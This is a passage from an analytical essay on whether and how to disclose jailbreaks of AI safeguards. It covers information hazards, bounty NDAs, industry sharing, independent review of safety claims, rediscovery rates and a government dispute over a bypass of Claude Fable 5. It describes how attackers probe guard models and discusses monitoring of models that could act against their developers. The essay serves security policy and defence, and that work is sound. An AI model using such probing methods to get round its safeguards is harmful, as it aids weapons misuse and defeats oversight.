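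Transluce's policy is less clear about a universal jailbreak that has no fix. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a security vulnerability requires a specific and feasible fix. Someone who found such a jailbreak would have no clear deadline and would have to rely on judgement.

Publishing only a general account also has drawbacks, since attackers learn that a method exists and roughly where to look, while other researchers get too little detail to check the claim. Such an account helps attackers more when the method is easy to rediscover from a description. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks gives some support to keeping such methods confidential. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and Anthropic may raise the overall rating if no fix is likely soon.

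## The case for keeping weaknesses confidential

Some jailbreaks may be too dangerous to publish even after the developer has fixed them. People who take this view would tell the developer, and perhaps a few other trusted parties, but would set no date for publication. They are mostly worried about universal jailbreaks that help with biological weapons, because an engineered disease could spread far beyond its first victims and its release could not be undone.

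### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "information hazard" to the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of the many types he lists matter most here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a skilled reader to work out the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public, because attackers may not have known which of the many available facts mattered.

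Disclosing a jailbreak can create three kinds of hazard. The exact prompt is data, and a description of the method is an idea. Attackers also learn where to spend their time when they hear that somebody got a certain model to help with pathogens. Advocates of coordinated disclosure would publish a general account of the jailbreak once the embargo ends, but leaving out the prompt removes only the first hazard.

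The strongest reason for keeping a weakness confidential is that a finder who withholds a jailbreak today can still publish it next month, but can't take it back once it is published. A finder who is unsure should therefore wait, at least if waiting does little harm. Waiting sometimes does a lot of harm, because an attacker who already has the method can keep using it while nobody else is guarding against it.

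The possible harm is also very large. If publishing a jailbreak raised the chance of an outbreak that killed a million people by one in 100,000, the expected toll would be ten deaths. Few publications do enough good to outweigh that. However, nobody can measure such a small probability, and almost any secret looks justified if the imagined disaster is big enough. This argument requires some evidence that the jailbreak gives real help with a weapon and that somebody would use it.

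There is some evidence that such people exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before there is a fix.

Supporters of confidentiality go further because they doubt that a fix removes the risk. A developer may train its guard model to catch the wording in a report without closing the underlying gap, and an attacker who reads that wording can then try variations. The same prompt may also work on another company's model, or on an already downloaded model that nobody can update. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a developer can often block a whole class of jailbreaks. Where it can, this argument is weaker for its own model but still applies to the others.

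Leaving the decision to each finder also makes harmful publication more likely as the number of finders grows. Suppose ten people independently find the same jailbreak, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper, and suggested that people in this position should give weight to what the others have decided. A finder who wants to publish could therefore ask why others who know about the jailbreak have kept quiet. If they all work for the developer or have signed its NDA, their silence is weak evidence of danger.

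### The bird flu papers

Biologists argued publicly about these questions in 2011 and 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The teams, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health, wanted to know whether the virus could gain this ability in nature. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

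The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both papers before publication. In December 2011 the panel unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The panel could only advise, so the decision was up to the journals. Their editors were willing to consider removing these details, but wanted the government to set up a way for scientists who needed them to get them.

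No system for sharing the mutations with only selected laboratories was ready in time. Laboratories in many countries watched for dangerous changes in bird flu, and somebody would have had to decide which of them could see the mutations, under which country's laws, and how to stop leaks. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a group of mostly flu researchers, who concluded that publishing the full papers later would do more for public health than publishing partial versions immediately. Flu researchers had already agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

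Both teams then revised their papers. Fouchier's new version made clear that ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had not died from it, contrary to what many people had assumed from early reports. The panel met again in March and unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper, but voted 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods and mutations included.

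The attempt to withhold the details therefore only delayed their publication by several months. No attack based on the papers has come to light, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because an attacker would have needed a skilled laboratory to use them. The panel's divided vote also shows that qualified people can read a dangerous paper in full and still disagree about releasing it.

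Restricted sharing should be much easier to arrange for jailbreaks than it was for the mutations, because far fewer people need the details. The panel's plan ran into trouble partly because many scattered laboratories had a good reason to see the mutations. With a jailbreak, the developers of the affected models need the exact wording to repair their safeguards, and a few testers need it to check the repair.

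### What bounty hunters agree to

AI companies already run their bounties for biological jailbreaks on the assumption that findings will stay private. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased version of its classifiers, in an invitation-only programme. The current version, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, runs all year and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the latest classifiers. To earn a payment, a jailbreak must draw detailed answers across that set. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric and has the final say.

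The NDA lets participants say publicly that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even a resolved one, or details of the classifiers, models or question set. Keeping the questions secret is a sensible precaution against attention hazards, because a list of the questions that most worry experts would help someone planning an attack.

Suppose a participant finds a universal jailbreak in March and Anthropic fixes it in April. In May she can tell a conference that she took part in the bounty, but she needs Anthropic's agreement to say that she succeeded, what general kind of method she used or how long the fix took. Anthropic may store, share and publish the data she submitted for as long as it likes.

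OpenAI has run similar bounties. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's biology and chemistry questions, and in 2026 it ran another biology bounty for GPT-5.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its terms as covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (completions are the model's answers), which leaves participants little they can discuss.

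The danger of biological weapons is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers private, but a weaker reason to stop someone from saying that a jailbreak existed and that the company has fixed it. Saying so could still be an attention hazard, but a small one, because the bounties already show attackers that the companies expect such jailbreaks to exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than the public.

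Anthropic is much more open about other kinds of weakness than about biological jailbreaks. It publishes flaws in other people's software after 30 or 45 days, and its programme for cyber jailbreaks has no NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, but the greater danger of biological jailbreaks could also explain it, because an outbreak can't be patched as most software flaws can. They would still like Anthropic to open a similar programme for biological jailbreaks.

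### Sharing among competitors

A finder who has signed an NDA can't safely warn the other companies whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call such a warning legally ambiguous, since neither company's terms clearly permit it. But the developer that receives the report can pass it on through a private channel that developers have built for this.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an undated statement, describes an early version of this kind of sharing. The company was testing a process through which AI developers could tell each other about serious risks and ways to reduce them. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their sharing agreement. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members can share information about weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, and about threats from people trying to break into or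 manipulate them. They can also warn each other about abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at developing biological weapons.

By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety methods, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They also used the agreement to write guidance on requests that could serve either research or an attack, and to build related test sets. The Forum planned to share some of this material more widely but considered it too sensitive to publish. Competitors that exchange private information have to avoid breaking antitrust law, so the Forum set up legal rules as well as secure technical systems.

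If a finder reports a biological jailbreak to one member, this arrangement lets every other member test its own models the same week without any attacker reading about it. That is an advantage over both a public post and a report that stops at one company. But sharing is voluntary, and a company might hesitate to tell its rivals about an embarrassing failure. The update includes no figures for how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them, or how many models they fixed as a result.

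Developers outside the Forum may not receive this information. The Forum intends to try sharing it with non-members, starting with other companies that build the most advanced models, but that would still leave out smaller developers and businesses such as the garden shop.

Governments also depend on developers' goodwill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) describes how a developer might voluntarily brief an agency on a new threat or on early results from its own testing, with the two sides deciding together what is useful to share. An agency that relies on such briefings can't easily ask about a jailbreak it hasn't heard of.

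### A warning without details

Officials have also used a different form of restricted sharing, in which they told the public that a weakness existed but kept the details secret. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some current encryption. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

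The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, and that Whitehouse, when asked why the details were secret, referred journalists to the NSA.

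Secrecy has a clear advantage here because replacing encryption takes years. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. If the agencies published the method now, capable attackers could use it against every system that hasn't switched. Operators don't need the method to act, since the same replacement was already available and officials had been recommending it before the discovery. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic.

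The warning still left operators unsure which systems to replace first. The NSA told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely, but did not say whether any of these had become weaker. A company that can afford to replace only three of its ten old systems this year can't tell which three are most exposed. The source of the warning was also unclear at first. Anthropic had published research on a possible attack against some of the newer encryption two days earlier, and nobody outside the agencies could tell whether they meant that work until Whitehouse said they did not.

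Outsiders also have to trust the agencies' motives. The NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American networks, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries don't know about. Nothing in the officials' statements indicates that this was the reason for secrecy, but the public can't rule it out. Anthropic was more open with its own results. It showed them to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published them for anyone to check, although publishing was safer in its case because the attack had no practical use yet.

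A similar warning about a jailbreak would help fewer people, because chatbot users can't repair the safeguard and can't choose a safer product if the affected companies are anonymous. The warning would be more useful to a business that had an alternative ready. The garden shop, for example, could add a second filter for questions about poisons without knowing which phrasing got past the first.

### Finders who won't stay quiet

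Confidentiality works only if the people who find weaknesses cooperate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid ways to report it. Supporters of the bounties can reasonably argue that a $35,000 payment makes selling less attractive. An NDA also gives a company some leverage over a participant who is tempted to publish.

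But the same NDA can keep careful people away. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, many commenters on Hacker News objected that participants would have to stay silent and would have no recourse if the company rejected their findings. One wrote that the subject was close to their interests but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Forum commenters are not a good sample of researchers, and some may never have planned to apply. Still, when a skilled finder stays away, the company loses a report, and the finder may still discover the jailbreak without any obligation to the company.

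A frustrated finder whose report leads to no action may also publish it for attention, in revenge or to force a fix. Confidentiality is meant to prevent such publication for the most dangerous jailbreaks, so its supporters have their own reason to want fast replies, fair grading and some public credit for finders.

### Can vetted reviewers replace publication?

The other main cost of secrecy is that outsiders can't check a company's claims about its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The public found out because Anthropic disclosed this in an August 2026 risk report. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but a less candid company could have said nothing, and users would have kept assuming that the classifiers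 covered everything.

A developer can let a few trusted outsiders see the confidential material and report on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that some safety information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. The company prefers to give reviewers deep access and have them publish their reasoning and conclusions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has shown that such a reviewer can find things the public can't. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They read the internal version of the August risk report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because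 the models were not yet capable enough. But some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So people who read only the public version would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. The review corrected this without releasing the examples, which is how supporters of the system hope it will work. Readers still had to accept METR's judgement of examples they could not see. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after its feedback.

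Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. In October 2026, it let six METR employees work in its offices with access similar to its own staff's, and they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

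METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have read it differently.

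Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. Protecting such information may be reasonable, but it serves a different purpose from withholding information that would help attackers. A reviewer's report would be easier to judge if it separated the two, so that readers could tell how much was withheld for commercial reasons. For comparison, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted in the text.

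Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside from an audit. These objections are about who reviews, and a government body or several competing reviewers could answer some of them.

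Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Auditors normally check claims against an agreed standard, and without one they have to rely on judgement. Other researchers can't help develop better standards if the evidence stays hidden.

Cotra's concern applies less to jailbreaks, because a reviewer can test them directly. The reviewer could run the jailbreak prompt with a fixed set of dangerous questions before and after the fix, ask a biologist to grade the answers, and publish how many questions the model answered each time. Nobody else would need to see the prompt. The test would not show whether a new variation could get through, so the reviewer would also have to try some variations. However, a participant would need Anthropic's consent under its current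 bounty terms before taking a jailbreak to such a reviewer.

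## Whether attackers would find the weakness anyway

Keeping a weakness confidential protects people only while attackers don't know about it. Hobbs and Dodd assumed that burglars already knew how to pick locks, while companies that require NDAs for biological jailbreaks assume that attackers could still learn something from disclosure. Researchers have measured how often people independently find the same software flaw, but they know much less about how often this happens with weaknesses in AI safeguards.

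### Swire's pit and hidden camera

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton administration, tried to explain why two groups of experts disagreed about secrecy. For decades, computer security researchers have opposed "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works protects it (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*). But military officers have long believed that revealing information helps the enemy.

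*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire 2001), an early draft of Swire's model, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may well fall in. But if friends see the fall, or the trespasser survives and warns them, they will walk around the pit. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and can't tell each other what they learned.

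Secrecy works badly for a firewall, which blocks unwanted traffic from a network. A hacker can send thousands of probes with almost no effort, see which ones get through and post the results online. Mass-market software has the same problem. Suppose a program has twelve weak points, and the designer has set traps at eleven of them that permanently freeze the program. An attacker with only one copy would be foolish to try, but an attacker with many copies can test a different weak point on each until one works.

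A public chatbot is more like the firewall than the pit. An attacker who is refused loses almost nothing and learns that the wording failed. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and over 99% for 5,000. Anyone who then reads the successful prompt on a forum may need only one attempt.

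The developer can make probing harder, though. When Swire presented the model on a security mailing list, Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't always true of a program running on someone else's system (Aitel 2004, *Security & Obscurity*). Most popular chatbots run on the developer's servers. If the developer closes an account after 20 attempts, the attacker in the example has a 2% chance of success per account.

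Monitoring is also easier to keep secret than a filter. Swire compared surveillance to a hidden camera, which, unlike the pit, an intruder may never notice. He also suggested filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks, so that intruders could not rely on what they had learned. A developer does something similar when it retrains its guard model. These measures don't work for a downloaded model, because attackers can probe their own copy unobserved for as long as they like.

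Real jailbreak attempts are not independent. The public bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts without producing a universal jailbreak. If a jailbreak depends on an idea that nobody in the crowd has had, thousands more attempts along the same lines may not find it. Someone who does have the idea knows something that most attackers probably don't.

### Who learns from publication

Swire's 2004 version of the model also considers how much disclosure helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* describes the result as a grid with four cases. The names below are Swire's, but the AI examples are new:

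| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **It helps attackers little** | Public domain: an old jailbreak that attackers and developers both know | Open source: a guard model's design, which outside researchers can test and improve |
| **It helps attackers a lot** | Military: a new jailbreak for a downloaded model that nobody can update | Information sharing: a new jailbreak that works on several companies' models and that they could all block |

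Public disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can warn them without also telling attackers, and nobody can order them to install a defence. This was true of the administrators who read Bugtraq. But someone who finds a weakness in a hosted chatbot can email the developer privately, and the developer can change the safeguard for everyone.

A hosted chatbot is therefore about as easy to attack as a firewall, but its defenders can communicate about as easily as those of a military base. The main benefit of publishing a jailbreak is still that it puts pressure on the developer. Publication does little harm if attackers could readily find the jailbreak themselves, but much more if they could not.

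Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, pointed out that it is hard to estimate what attackers learn and that underestimating it leads to bad decisions. A developer may think a weakness would take weeks to find when somebody has already found it. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make.

Shostack also argued that attackers don't need to know everything, only enough to succeed. Swire replied that, to the extent this is true, there is less reason to avoid disclosure. Likewise, an attacker who already has a working jailbreak gains little from a second that gives the same help. A finder therefore needs to consider whether attackers have any equally useful method, as well as whether they would discover this one.

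### The argument that AI favours attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing publication norms from software security. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that a malicious group could do the same and that withholding the model was futile.

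Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for the chance that attackers would get the knowledge without publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. They argue that showing some attackers could do this isn't enough. A government running a disinformation campaign may employ people who can repeat the research, but many other attackers have less talent and computing power. Even among those who could rebuild a model from a paper, few might have thought of the idea themselves.

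The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A ready-made exploit widens the range because almost anyone can run it, and a jailbreak prompt can do the same. A general description helps fewer people because they have to work out the rest themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon. If every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published, so they want each researcher to choose the policy that the whole field should follow. This is sensible when other finders might cooperate, but less convincing when a finder knows that an uncooperative rival is about to post the same jailbreak.

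Their other main argument is that some weaknesses are much harder for defenders to remove than software flaws. A software company can often write a patch in weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and spreads automatically. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to make a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

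Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often more like the master key, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. People reasonably rely on a familiar voice, and a software patch can't change that habit. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require companies to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

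A public detector can also help attackers. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that the articles its detector let through were harder to detect than the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe cite this as one reason not to make a detector freely available. The same reasoning applies to a guard model, because an attacker with a copy can test prompts privately until one passes.

Finally, the defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, who are more likely than attackers to make the discovery themselves, in which case publication adds little to the defence. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out other benefits of openness, such as making AI companies easier to hold accountable, which could outweigh the loss of security.

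Only part of this argument applies to jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing mainly about research that gives people new abilities, whereas a jailbreak is a weakness in particular products, and a developer may be able to block it centrally. Under their framework, that is a reason to expect more benefit from disclosure, provided the fix works. The Goldilocks zone applies more easily. The point about social habits does too, because people who receive a convincing scam written by a jailbroken chatbot can't protect themselves by updating the chatbot.

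### How often people find the same software flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. One, the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), used records obtained from a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits for them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all for flaws that had no public fix when the group found them. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of those flaws other people had since found and made public.

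They assumed that the owner of such a collection regularly threw out flaws that had become public. The typical loss was 5.76% of the collection with a yearly clear-out and 0.87% with one every 90 days. If the owner threw nothing out for the whole 14 years, about 40% of the collection became public.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long a flaw would stay unknown to the public, using the 127 exploits with suitable records. The average was 6.9 years, but a quarter became public within about 18 months. Neither the type of flaw nor the type of software clearly predicted how long a flaw stayed unknown, although the sample may have been too small to show a difference. Someone who finds a flaw therefore can't assume it will stay secret just because it looks obscure.

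Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the records of software projects instead. They looked for flaws that at least two separate parties had reported, mostly flaws of high or critical severity:

| Software | Flaws in the sample | Share found more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 3.5% |
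| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These figures replace the rate of 15% to 20% within a year that Herr and Schneier reported in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* in July 2017. After critics pointed out problems with the Chrome data, Herr and Schneier explained in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) that many of the supposed duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also withdrew an estimate of how many of the flaws kept secret by the NSA had been rediscovered by others, which they said was only a thought experiment.

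The revised rate is still about twice RAND's yearly figure, probably because the studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that more than one person reported to the same project, often while looking at the same new code. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that one private team had already found. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such a team may look for different flaws and use different methods, such as studying code by hand instead of testing it automatically.

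RAND's lower rate is probably a better guide to a jailbreak that took a specialist team months to develop. The higher rate is a better guide to one that someone came across while many other people were testing the same chatbot. Both are only rough guides, because the studies cover software flaws from before 2018. AI tools now search for such flaws, and Anthropic and Project Zero say rediscovery has become more likely.

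The studies also miss some of the discoveries that matter most. A criminal who finds a flaw has no reason to report it, and RAND would count a flaw as unknown even if a foreign intelligence agency had been using it for years. Incomplete records cause further gaps. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the 3.5% doesn't include this rediscovery.

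Much of the measured risk of rediscovery falls within even a 30-day embargo. For Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second finder within a month and 10.2% within a year. For Android, the figures were 13.9% and 21.9%. The later risk may be higher than measured, however, because people have little reason to report a flaw after a patch comes out.

Serious flaws may be less likely than others to be found by a second person. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, told Herr and colleagues that its customers received duplicate reports for 16.9% of flaws in the most severe class, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, to measure how difficult flaws were to find, and concluded that discovering and patching flaws makes the remaining ones harder for attackers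 to find. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, the most dangerous ones in a well-tested model would be the least likely to be found by a second person, which would support keeping them private for longer.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

Rediscovery rates measure how often someone else finds a flaw, but not how many attackers use it. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, researchers at the security company Symantec, studied attackers' use of flaws with records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data. They searched the records for the first appearance of each malicious file known to exploit a particular flaw. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, somebody had been using the flaw in secret.

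Researchers found 18 software flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had secretly exploited before the flaws were disclosed, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), a summary of the work, reports that the attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and some lasted up to two and a half years. During that time secrecy did not protect the victims, and the people who could have written a patch may not have known that one was needed.

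However, the number of attacks increased by "up to five orders of magnitude", or as much as 100,000 times, once the flaws became public, according to the researchers quoted in The Register (2012). The attackers who knew about a flaw in secret were evidently a small fraction of those who would use it after disclosure, so it is misleading to say that attackers "already know" about a weakness when only some of them do.

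Bilge and Dumitras selected flaws that attackers had used, so their results don't show what share of all secret flaws attackers know about. The 100,000-fold increase is the top of the range. It also measures the number of attacks rather than the damage they did, and a thousand crude attacks on patched computers may do less damage than one careful attack on a chosen victim.

Disclosure may now lead to attacks sooner. In RAND's data, the private group took a median of 22 days to turn a newly found flaw into a working exploit, and finished 71% of its exploits within a month. AI can now sometimes build an exploit from a patch in half an hour, though the two times are not directly comparable because starting from a patch is easier. Attackers can use a published jailbreak prompt without first building an exploit.

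### What is known about jailbreaks

Nobody appears to have published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates because software projects kept records that outsiders could examine. Companies that run jailbreak bounties could probably count duplicates among their own submissions, but their NDAs stop participants from comparing results in public. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could count duplicates for several developers at once.

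Anyone counting how often jailbreaks are rediscovered would have to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. Two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same gap in a guard model's training. Counting only identical prompts would make rediscovery look rare, while treating all role-play prompts as one jailbreak would make it look almost certain. A practical test would be whether a fix for one prompt also stops the other.

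A developer could also estimate the chance that attackers would find a weakness by asking skilled testers who have not seen a jailbreak to look for one that gives the same help. The group would need to be fairly large. If five testers each spent a week and all failed, the true success rate for such testers could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 failures, the upper limit falls to about 10%. Results like these would give a firmer basis to the discoverability score in Anthropic's draft severity scale.

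The best available evidence is indirect. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* tests, common techniques broke two of the four models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave put the number of universal jailbreaks at tens to hundreds. Publishing one more for those two models would add little danger. Publishing one for either of the other models would help attackers more, because working universal jailbreaks for them are harder to find.

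The effect of publication also depends on how long a prompt remains useful. A prompt that one developer has blocked may still work on other models, so people have a reason to keep copies. Developers could measure how long prompts remain useful by regularly testing old public prompts on their current models and publishing the share that still work.

Some attackers are certainly trying to get around AI safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. They also cite reports that Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, with aims that include fixing problems with weapons, designing new explosive devices and planning attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether these groups found their own jailbreaks or copied them from the internet. Publication helped any group that copied its jailbreaks, but keeping similar jailbreaks secret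 would have done little to stop a group that found its own. Once one member finds or copies a method, a group that trains its members can teach it to the rest.

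## How severity is judged, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

A finder deciding whether to publish a jailbreak has to judge how much harm it could do, and well-informed people can disagree widely about that. In June 2026 the US government treated a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards as a threat to national security. Anthropic thought the bypass had produced only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Fable 5 was offline worldwide for nearly three weeks before the government let it return, and Anthropic then proposed a scale for grading future jailbreaks.

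### From Amazon's tests to the White House

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use such models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was released to the general public, so its safeguards had to block the most dangerous of these skills.

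The government and Anthropic already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, when officials were uneasy about how widely Anthropic was sharing Mythos. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the government's action without being the whole reason for it.

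Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass within days of the launch. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, although Kahn (2026) had written three days earlier in *'Fix this code'* that the date of first contact was unclear. Amazon's reason for running the tests is also unclear. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, officials would probably have heard about any serious finding, whatever Anthropic did about it.

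The finding reached the White House on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a scheduled call about something else. Officials told him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy described the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

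On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic needed government approval before any foreign national, including those living in the US and some of its own staff, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

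A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that night after realising the order would take the models offline, and that Lutnick said this was the goal (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)).

### What the two sides dispute

Much of what is known about those two days comes from unnamed people on one side or the other. Their accounts, in Nolan's article and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), conflict on several points:

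| Disputed point | Anthropic's side | The administration's side |
|---|---|---|
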